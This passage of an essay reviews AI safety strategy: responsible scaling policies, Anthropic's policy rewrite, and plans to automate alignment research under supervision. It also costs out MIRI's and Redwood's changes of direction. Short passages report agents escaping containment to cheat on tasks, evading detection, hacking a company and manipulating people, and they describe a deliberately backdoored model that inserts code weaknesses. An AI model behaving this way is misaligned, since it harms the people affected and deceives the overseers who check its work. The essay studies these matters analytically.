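More labour may not produce the missing ideas. ARC has no exact definition of the kind of explanation it wants, so an AI can't simply search for one. Christiano warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, just when people have little time to check it. Faster AI progress also produces larger networks to explain. If the resources needed to explain a network grow faster than those needed to train it, even very many AI researchers will fall behind. ARC says it is prepared to abandon any method with this problem.

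The small trained networks that ARC still can't explain are a good early test of whether AI labour can rescue the programme. If it can, it should be able to explain those networks long before anyone relies on it to explain a frontier model.

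## Did the plan to buy time and let AI do the alignment work hold up?

The hope that AI will finish safety researchers' work is older than ARC's attempt to automate its own. In *Have we already lost?*, Chan described the plan for "victory" as it stood in mid-2024:

1. **Buy time.** Companies would promise to stop if their AI became dangerous before their safeguards were ready. A less popular alternative was for one careful company to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.
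2. **Get useful work out of AI.** Researchers would build AI that made them two or three times as productive. They would keep it under control with methods that didn't have to work on anything much stronger.
3. **Turn that work into solutions.** People would use the AI's output to solve the technical and political problems of superintelligence. Chan says this step got the least thought, and many people hoped to improvise.

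A commenter objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, California, and not the plan of the whole field. The objection is fair, since MIRI spent 2024 campaigning for a halt and, according to the commenter, Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had tried to keep other plans alive. But the circle around Constellation was influential and carried out much of its plan. Its members put a lot of effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for aligning or controlling current models.

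The plan depended on four assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies might accept conditional promises.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment unaided.
- Fairly weak AI could do a lot of useful work under imperfect supervision.
- Researchers could state the problems clearly enough for AI to work on them.

Researchers probably did need AI's help, since they still haven't solved alignment and AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. The plan's other assumptions have held up less well.

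### Promises to stop

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which Christiano helped to shape, made the original case for conditional promises. A company would list the abilities its safeguards couldn't handle, test its models for them, and stop development if a model gained one before the safeguards had improved enough. For example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company would need strong security against theft and reliable limits on what users could get from the model. People who feared AI and people who thought the fear was premature could both accept this, because development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared.

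Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fall behind. One of its researchers argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step.

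METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks, and by early 2026 11 companies besides Anthropic had them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. That met METR's hope for the number of policies, but Chan thinks many were much weaker than Anthropic's. Several don't mention withdrawing a model, and Chan thinks Elon Musk's xAI has plausibly broken its own policy already.

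In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy too. Williams and Freund compare the versions:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No promise to pause |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic adds the strongest ones only if rivals do or it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
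| AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had made it easy to think it would pause regardless of what its rivals did, but he also pointed out that the policy had always let Anthropic revise its promises. A critic replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies. The critic is more convincing about the original version, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the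 exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but did so in a footnote.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged what had gone wrong. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standard alone.

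When crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, a company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the entry-level researcher threshold.

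Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but they still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without adding the reports.

The bet on these policies was reasonable when METR made it, partly because METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient" and wanted regulation as well. The bet did achieve something. To meet its own rules, Anthropic developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union have started to require safety frameworks from leading developers. But the plan relied on companies to stop themselves, and it lacked two things this required: thresholds that people could recognise and promises that could survive competition.

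On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had postponed training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it had postponed the release. Amodei may extend the delay in January.

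By then Anthropic's policy no longer contained a promise to pause, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. An executive had defended the February rewrite in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The November delay shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

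### AI as an alignment researcher

OpenAI made the most public bet on AI doing alignment work. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and planned to begin by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person.

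The team's best-known experiment simulated people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. With the best method, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor on language tasks and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. A strong model can therefore avoid repeating some of its supervisor's mistakes, but GPT-4 still did worse than it would have if trained on correct labels.

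In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The team's end is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team never had the time or, by Leike's account, the resources to find out. It is much better evidence against relying on a company's promise of computing power when its commercial teams want the same chips.

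Leike moved to Anthropic, which Ngo believes has pushed hard to automate alignment research. One of the company's clearest results so far concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method that could match the combined efforts of these several hundred people at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It had only moderate confidence of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met the goal in October with an automated system, which it had compared with the outsiders' results from April to September.

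This is useful safety work, and it was ready almost three months early. But Anthropic evaluated its own result, and the task, like a mathematical proof, is unusually easy to check, since a jailbreak either gets the dangerous answer or doesn't.

AI's abilities are least proven on questions that nobody knows how to grade, such as whether a model would stay honest once it could overpower its supervisors. Chan's plan assumed that people could turn enough of alignment into problems with checkable answers. ARC's difficulty in defining what counts as an explanation suggests that stating the problems may be a large part of the research.

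Ngo makes a different objection in *What just happened?*, that an AI good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable, so automating alignment research will speed up capabilities research too. He thinks that if companies had automated alignment research a few years ago, it could easily have produced reasoning models. He also expects methods for grading hard-to-check work to produce valuable training data for current models, but not to be reliable enough to supervise much stronger ones.

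Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose safety researchers need six more years at their present speed, while dangerous AI is four years away:

| | Safety work takes | Dangerous AI arrives in | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 72 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| AI makes both kinds of research 3 times as fast | 24 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast and other AI research 3 times as fast | 48 months | 16 months | 32 months |

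If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety researchers still finish too late, but they need a much shorter pause. AI labour can therefore be worth having even if Ngo is right that it speeds up everything. If AI helps capabilities research more, safety researchers need a longer pause than if AI had not helped at all. This is quite plausible because capabilities researchers can often use a test score to see whether an idea has worked.

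In the table's most favourable case, researchers need an eight-month pause, and Anthropic's six-week delay would cover less than a fifth of it. Anthropic may not be able to delay much longer than that. CA23 (2026) thinks in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month on current trends.

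### Can people still check the work?

People also have to supervise an AI that does safety research, since a misaligned one could hide a flaw in its results. In April 2026, Chan wrote in *Have we already lost?* that this was going better than expected, because improvised alignment and control methods had kept working on more capable models than some people had predicted. Chan added that models were bad at acting secretly, that the reasoning at least OpenAI's models wrote out was still fairly honest, and that nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a company's work or develop a consistent goal of its own. A commenter doubted that this was good news, because Kokotajlo's scenario would predict the same for this stage, before AI starts to scheme.

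Some of these reasons for hope soon looked weaker. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. These agents seem to have been trying to complete tasks, not to take control, so Chan's point about consistent goals may still be true, but the claim that models are bad at acting secretly is harder to defend.

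In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they are doing. This is a problem for the plan because people may need to know why an AI made a conceptual argument about alignment in order to judge it, whereas they can check a jailbreak or a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Companies are likely to hand more of this conceptual research to AI just as its reasons become harder to see.

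### Working inside Anthropic

The plan also treated Anthropic as a place to do technical research, try out voluntary commitments and gain influence over the industry. In *Have we already lost?*, Chan estimated that, weighted by skill, Anthropic employed a large minority of the field's talent in 2024 and a clear majority by 2026. For example, Joe Carlsmith, who had led work on the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design its models' character. Karnofsky had also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

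Chan concluded that the safety community no longer really existed independently of Anthropic. Commenters called this an exaggeration, because many other organisations work on safety, especially in policy and public opinion. They found the claim more plausible for technical research. Many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and an outsider who discovers something can't be sure a company hasn't already found it and kept it private.

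The bet on Anthropic has succeeded commercially. In 2024 many people doubted that it could keep up with richer rivals, but by April 2026 Chan thought its models were as good as OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic went public in November and was worth about $1.76 trillion after the first day, though its value then fell towards $1 trillion. Safety researchers who had joined the company were now at one of the few places where their decisions could affect the most advanced AI.

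Some of them left that autumn. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR because he thought independent checks were needed and the public couldn't see what was happening inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his warnings on social media. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI that improves itself.

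In October Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an open letter asking people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough and that companies wanted their next model to be easy to ship, which sometimes conflicted with safety. Bengio has his own bet, LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and his letter invited readers to join the effort outside the companies.

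Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for building AI at a company that cares about safety. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of scaling policies is some evidence that this works, although many of the copies were weak.

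Insiders can also act quickly when their company agrees, in ways that outside groups can't. In late 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and similar work, after moving dozens earlier.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic's example also makes other companies race towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without being in front, though less powerfully.

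Benton says many of his former colleagues believe they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their places, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm. The right choice depends on whether the person changes what the company does. Somebody who can delay a release or redirect a hundred engineers may do more good inside the company. That is much harder to believe of somebody who mainly makes a model more pleasant to use.

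The community's choice is easier to judge than any one person's. Sending so much talent to Anthropic left fewer technical experts who could check the company's claims without depending on it for a salary. People could have foreseen this in 2024, when Anthropic was already the field's largest employer. METR's embedded reviewers and moves like Benton's can repair some of the damage.

### Government support disappeared and partly returned

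Company promises were supposed to lead to laws. On the night of the US election in November 2024, Chan decided that AI governance would be on "hard mode". President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and some members of his administration openly opposed the field. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that safety had not yet gained much support in federal politics, where competitiveness and economic growth took priority. The administration also labelled Anthropic a risk to the government's supply chain, which Chan describes as a failed negotiating tactic.

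Chan still saw reasons for hope. Hardly anyone wants to die because of misaligned AI, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams from 2024 had survived. American voters were very sceptical of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity use. Faster progress had also made the danger easier to see, as when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it could find weaknesses in software. A commenter warned that what the average voter wants might do little to prevent extinction and could make useful laws harder to pass.

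Chan was right that concrete dangers would get more attention than abstract ones. After the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the UN Security Council met on the subject in September 2026. Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for AI development to slow down. The White House published an accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

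Amodei now wants legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. A legal wait would apply to every American developer, so a company could use the time to work on safety without falling behind its American rivals. Bengio doubts that governments will pass strong enough rules in time.

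## What did the changes of direction cost?

MIRI, Redwood and ARIA all dropped work that they had built their budgets around. A change of direction like this can cost five things:

- **Money** that went into the abandoned work.
- **Researcher years**, the time that skilled people spent on it.
- **Delay** before the new work produces anything.
- **Trust**, if donors or colleagues feel misled.
- **The better alternative**, meaning whatever the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere.

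Salvage value reduces the bill. As a rough formula:

net cost = spending × (1 − share reused) + cost of delay

Suppose the family by the river spends $10,000 on a pump and flood barriers, then learns that wind is the real danger. It sells the equipment for $4,000, 40% of what it paid. Rain does $1,500 of damage before the roofers arrive, so the net cost is $10,000 × 0.6 + $1,500 = $7,500.

Salaries make up most of a research institute's spending, so the formula already includes most of the researcher years. It leaves out lost trust and the better alternative that was passed up, which are much harder to price.

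### MIRI's accounts

MIRI's second programme, the search for a replacement for gradient descent, is the easiest case to cost because MIRI published its growth plans and files public tax returns. MIRI (2017) expected its budget to reach $3.5 million in 2019 if it hired all the researchers it wanted. It ended up spending far more. The table compares the expenses in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax returns, with forecasts that MIRI made about a year ahead:

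| Year | Forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | | $1.76 million |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | $2.12 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | $7.72 million |

MIRI's own totals differ slightly because it counts some expenses differently. It put 2020 at slightly over $7.4 million, for example.

Some of the overshoot was deliberate. MIRI (2018) explained that donors had given more than it expected, so it ran more recruitment workshops, raised some salaries and was less strict about the price of a new office. The pandemic added relocation costs in 2020.

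MIRI spent $19.5 million in total from 2017 to 2020, but that is more than the programme cost. MIRI says that the new research was its largest focus in those years and that many other projects ran alongside it. The growth in spending is a better guide, because MIRI expanded mainly because it thought the new research would benefit from a larger team. Four more years at the 2016 rate would have cost $7.1 million, so the expansion cost about $12.5 million. That figure includes some spending that had little to do with the programme and omits the salaries of existing staff who switched to it, so it could be too high or too low.

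The staffing figures are even rougher. MIRI (2019) reported that a ninth new researcher would bring the team to 20 in early 2020, which implies about 11 at the end of 2017. That comes to roughly 60 researcher years over the four years, across all of MIRI's research. If half of that time went into the new programme, it used about 30 researcher years, equivalent to six five-year doctorates.

To estimate the cost of delay, we can look at 2021 and 2022, when MIRI was searching for a better plan. It spent $12.1 million in those two years. Some of its research continued as before, so the estimate below counts only half of the money as a cost of delay. The shares reused are guesses, and the whole table is illustrative:

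| Share reused | Spending lost | Cost of delay | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10% | $11.2 million | $6.1 million | $17.3 million |
| Middle, 30% | $8.7 million | $6.1 million | $14.8 million |
| High, 60% | $5.0 million | $6.1 million | $11.1 million |

If the programme had used all of the $19.5 million, the middle estimate would rise to almost $20 million. If MIRI reused 60% of the work, the delay cost more than the lost research did.

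A net cost of $15 million doesn't mean that MIRI wasted $15 million, because even a well-chosen long shot usually fails.

### The price of stopping later

MIRI's spending rose so quickly that the date it stopped made a large difference. The next table counts only spending above the 2016 level and again assumes that MIRI could reuse 30% of the work:

| Programme stops at the end of | Extra spending by then | Spending lost |
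|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 2019 | $6.5 million | $4.6 million |
| 2020 (the actual date) | $12.5 million | $8.7 million |
| 2021, if spending had stayed at the 2020 rate | $18.4 million | $12.9 million |

Almost half of the extra money was spent in the final year. In December 2019 Soares was already disappointed by the lack of exciting results, but MIRI planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021.

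This doesn't prove that MIRI should have stopped in 2019. Several of the new staff had arrived that year, and a programme that needs engineers can't be tested fairly until it has them. For a donor who values success at $200 million, another year at $6 million is worth funding if it raises the chance of success by more than three percentage points.

Time, the reason that Soares gave, was a better one for stopping, because no donor can replace a lost year.

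ARIA's change of direction wasted less because it came earlier. ARIA had not yet awarded the £18 million in its competition, so it could spend all the money elsewhere. The applicants lost the time they had put into their proposals, but no research team had to disband.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

A funder has its own record of changes. Open Philanthropy made these grants to MIRI:

| Year | Amount | Terms |
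|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2018 | $150,000 | For retraining people to work on alignment |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

The total is $14.8 million. The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds, also lists that figure.

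In 2016 Open Philanthropy also considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of doubts about agent foundations. By the time of the 2017 grant, which came to $1.25 million a year, Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The earlier refusal therefore mostly delayed MIRI's growth.

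Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI is harder to defend. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It received a very positive review of logical induction in 2017, but by 2020 MIRI was keeping most of its work private, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) announced the grant in April as its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, the grant would cover about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years, but MIRI gave up on its main programme before the first year ended.

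The change was easier because the grant was for general support, and MIRI could spend it on looking for a new plan without asking permission. If the money had been only for the 2017 programme, MIRI would have had a reason to keep the programme going or to overstate its progress.

Redwood received more than MIRI did. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021, around the time Redwood was working on the injury filter. In 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and in 2023 it gave another $5.3 million, as Redwood was turning to safeguards against misaligned models. These grants, $25.4 million in all, were also for general support. They paid for the later work as well as the filter, so most of the money may not be a cost of changing direction.

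Open Philanthropy made a bigger bet on OpenAI, granting it $30 million over three years from 2017, twice what it gave MIRI in total. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the research it funded. It thought plans for ten or more years ahead were very unreliable, and that a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to many possible futures.

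The $30 million grant to OpenAI was an attempt to avoid betting on one scenario, but it still depended on OpenAI becoming important and on a board seat giving Open Philanthropy real influence. OpenAI did become important. The influence is much harder to establish, because outsiders can't see what the board would have done without Karnofsky. The formula doesn't apply here, because the grant didn't fund a research programme that anyone later abandoned. Its cost depends on what else the money could have funded and on whether the grant helped to speed up AI.

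### People and ideas that moved

The people were probably the most valuable thing MIRI salvaged. Buck Shlegeris, who helped MIRI recruit engineers, went on to lead Redwood. Seraphina Nix, the ninth of the new researchers, co-wrote Redwood's paper on the injury filter two years later. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic.

MIRI's recruitment also helped groups it did not control. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers. One participant joined MIRI full time, four became interns, and several joined other safety organisations. MIRI also used Open Philanthropy's retraining money to support two people while they learned alignment research, and one of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI.

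A strict count would include only people who would not have worked on safety anyway. Some of MIRI's recruits surely would have, since they were already interested in the subject. But even they may have started sooner or learned faster because MIRI paid them to.

One of MIRI's ideas also became the subject of later experiments. As a research intern, Hubinger wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. They warned that training a network for one goal might produce a system that pursues a different goal, and that such a system might behave well only during training. In 2024 Hubinger and others at Anthropic deliberately built a model with this kind of fault. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

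The experiment shows how people can take an idea from a theoretical group and test it on real models. It doesn't show that such faults arise by themselves, because the researchers put this one in.

However, the idea did not come from the secret programme. MIRI published the paper and classed it with its agent foundations work. In 2020 MIRI thought it might carry some theories from the secret programme into later plans, but outsiders can't know whether it did. That is a reason to prefer the low or middle row of the estimate. MIRI's staff could pass on their skills, but other researchers couldn't use results they had never seen.

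### How far people had to move

Research on other sciences suggests that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern across fields, career stages and funding contexts.

Redwood's change was fairly small. People had attacked its injury filter to find weaknesses, and in its later research one team also attacks safeguards that another has built. The staff could keep using what they knew about language models. MIRI went from writing experimental software in Haskell to persuading governments, which requires almost entirely different skills. Some of its staff left because the new direction didn't suit them. Its best-known work since the change, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out almost five years after MIRI gave up on the secret programme.

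Funders can pay researchers to change topics, but it is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding. But the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may have outweighed the extra cost. A safety funder might find the same if a new programme attracts stronger applicants than the old one.

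It is less clear that MIRI's researchers gave up something much better between 2017 and 2020. They could have spent more time on the machine learning agenda that MIRI announced in 2016, but even Christiano's machine learning work from those years could perhaps have waited for larger models. By 2021 and 2022, models were good enough for more useful experiments, and MIRI was still looking for a plan. Its researchers therefore probably gave up more during that delay than during the programme itself.

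### Trust and reserves

Contributions to MIRI rose from $7.6 million in 2020, when it announced that a major programme had failed, to $25.8 million in 2021. A few large gifts can account for a jump like that, so it is weak evidence that admitting failure helps fundraising. But it is some evidence that an institute can survive such an admission.

MIRI's savings also let it try its next change of direction, a new policy plan, without first having to convince donors of it. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million, according to ProPublica. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024.

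In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried about a different loss of trust. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, some of the harm fell on other safety groups and doesn't appear in MIRI's accounts. Changing programmes would not have repaired this, because the problem was how MIRI presented its ideas.

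### A field that changed by growing

The field has changed direction much more than any one institute. A dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations, gives a rough picture. Foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations and forecasting, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety, which includes interpretability and RLHF, rose to about 60%.

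The dataset counts the events its compiler collected, not the amount of work people did, and it covers recent years in much more detail. The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. The last period has 82 events, excluding grants and other funding, and 6% of those is about five. On this count, foundations and strategy work hardly shrank, and its share fell because other kinds of work grew.

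If that is right, the field avoided much of the disruption of changing direction, because newcomers who start on language models have no earlier programme, such as MIRI's, to abandon. The same dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024, compared with 14 closures or changes of focus in the whole period. A separate search for safety papers found 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

Safety groups lost very little money compared with spending on AI in general. The middle estimate of MIRI's loss is less than 0.01% of $200 billion, the lower end of the range Habryka used for total AI investment in early 2023. This comparison is a little misleading because safety researchers could never have redirected that investment. By one estimate, effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and MIRI's budget that year was equal to 15% of that. The field was so small that losing 30 researcher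 years was serious, even though losing the money was not.

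## Why did arguments about where effort matters most go wrong?

Most of the people who made these bets had an argument for why their work would make an unusually large difference. Several of those arguments turned out to be wrong, and people looking back disagree about why. The cause matters in practice because better forecasts won't help someone who chooses whichever forecast suits them.

### Wrong forecasts

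The simplest explanation is that people misjudged what AI would be like and when it would arrive. Cotra's date was probably too late, while the five-year forecasts of 2017 were too early, and honest mistakes often fall on both sides like this.

People with no stake in AI safety made similar mistakes. In *What just happened?*, Rif Saurous recalls his time as a graduate student in a machine learning laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, when he and his colleagues more or less dismissed neural networks. They admired the results of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technique, but could never get their copies of his networks to train. They preferred methods that had tidier mathematics and were easier to train, and they treated each advantage as support for the other.

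But some of the disputed choices were made by people who had forecast well. Christiano and Amodei were largely right about the kind of AI that was coming, and their critics object to what they did about it. MIRI's second programme doesn't fit the explanation well either, because its approach conflicted with MIRI's own forecast of what AI would look like if it came soon.

### Convenient futures

Ngo blames motivated reasoning. For example, a safety researcher offered a well-paid job at an AI company might ask how much worse things would be if someone else took it. Accepting looks like a public service if the replacement would be careless, but not if they would be just as careful. Nobody will find out who the replacement would have been, so the researcher can believe whichever answer is more comfortable.

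In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments about where effort matters most to the reasoning of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to stay in until just before it bursts. A few people may manage this, but many more will think they can, and their money makes the bubble bigger.

Ngo's best evidence concerns the overhang argument. He recalls Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help use up spare computing power before it became dangerous. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would create more spare computing power. If someone drops an argument as soon as it becomes inconvenient, it probably wasn't their main reason. As evidence against himself, Ngo reports finding that he had once voted down an early post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably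 because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Another of Ngo's examples is weaker. Some researchers had defended language models as a safer path than reinforcement learning, and safety researchers at all three leading companies then added RLHF to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything from reward and still use a little reinforcement learning to make a language model more helpful.

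Motivated reasoning explains MIRI's choices less well, at least if the motive is money or prestige. MIRI put off donors with its secrecy and publicly admitted that its main programme had failed. Its researchers may have favoured futures that called for the mathematics they enjoyed. But if enjoyment counts as a motive, motivated reasoning can explain almost any choice, which makes it as hard to test as the arguments Ngo criticises.

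Sam Marks of Anthropic would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. This suggests a thoughtful person can reach those conclusions sincerely, though Marks has similar incentives. Marks proposes a useful check, asking whether you would be glad for every AI developer to read your research. If so, you probably aren't doing it mainly to help your own company win. Marks now publishes less, partly for mundane reasons, and admits this may be a bad sign.

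### Bad strategy

Wei Dai thinks these arguments went wrong because people, MIRI included, are bad at strategy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that MIRI's small-team plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. The team would have relied on its own untested theory of what makes something right or wrong. It also would have had little chance of finding every important safety problem in time, since some are hard even to notice.

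Dai was already making this criticism in 2013, when *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* asked how such a team could ever be justifiably confident that it had correctly solved a wide range of philosophical problems, given how rarely anyone has solved even one. A commenter answered that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. This is a fair point about philosophy as a whole, but it gives little reason to expect one small team to solve many such problems by a deadline.

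This diagnosis fits the Friendly AI plan better than any of the others, but its weakness is that it applies to everyone. Ngo complained that it comes close to a general argument for doubting anything. Dai replied that general doubt had only shown where to look for specific errors, which is a sensible way to use it. But it doesn't help a funder choose between plans if the people who wrote them are all bad at strategy.

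### Too much theory, too few outsiders

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, published interviews with 17 experts in the field as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). The interviewer spoke to them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, about the field's biggest mistakes:

| Criticism | People who made it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
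| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The field helped to create the three leading AI companies, which was probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thinking | 4 |

The interviewer chose the experts "pseudo-randomly", looking for people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in their opinions and backgrounds. Several criticisms were about MIRI, but nobody there was available to answer them. The numbers are minimums, since an expert who didn't mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one.

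The timing of the interviews also matters, because they began a few months after ChatGPT came out, when theories about other kinds of AI looked especially bad. Evan Hubinger defended the older work by pointing out that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, Hubinger thought the best work was all empirical.

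It is reasonable to criticise agent foundations as too theoretical, since it didn't produce anything that AI developers use. But RLHF was one of the most practical bets in this history, and Ngo criticises it more severely than he does the theoretical work. Experiments can show whether a method works, but not whether developing it will make the world safer.

Insularity could explain why so many people made the same bets. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, and their work clusters around a few topics. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, is itself part of the community it criticises. It also acknowledges that insularity saves time, because even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and newer AI models may have made the results less useful by then.

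Ngo makes almost the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, cared too much about what outsiders thought. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, and later recalled that the most important fact about MIRI to him had been its lack of impressive endorsements. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI.

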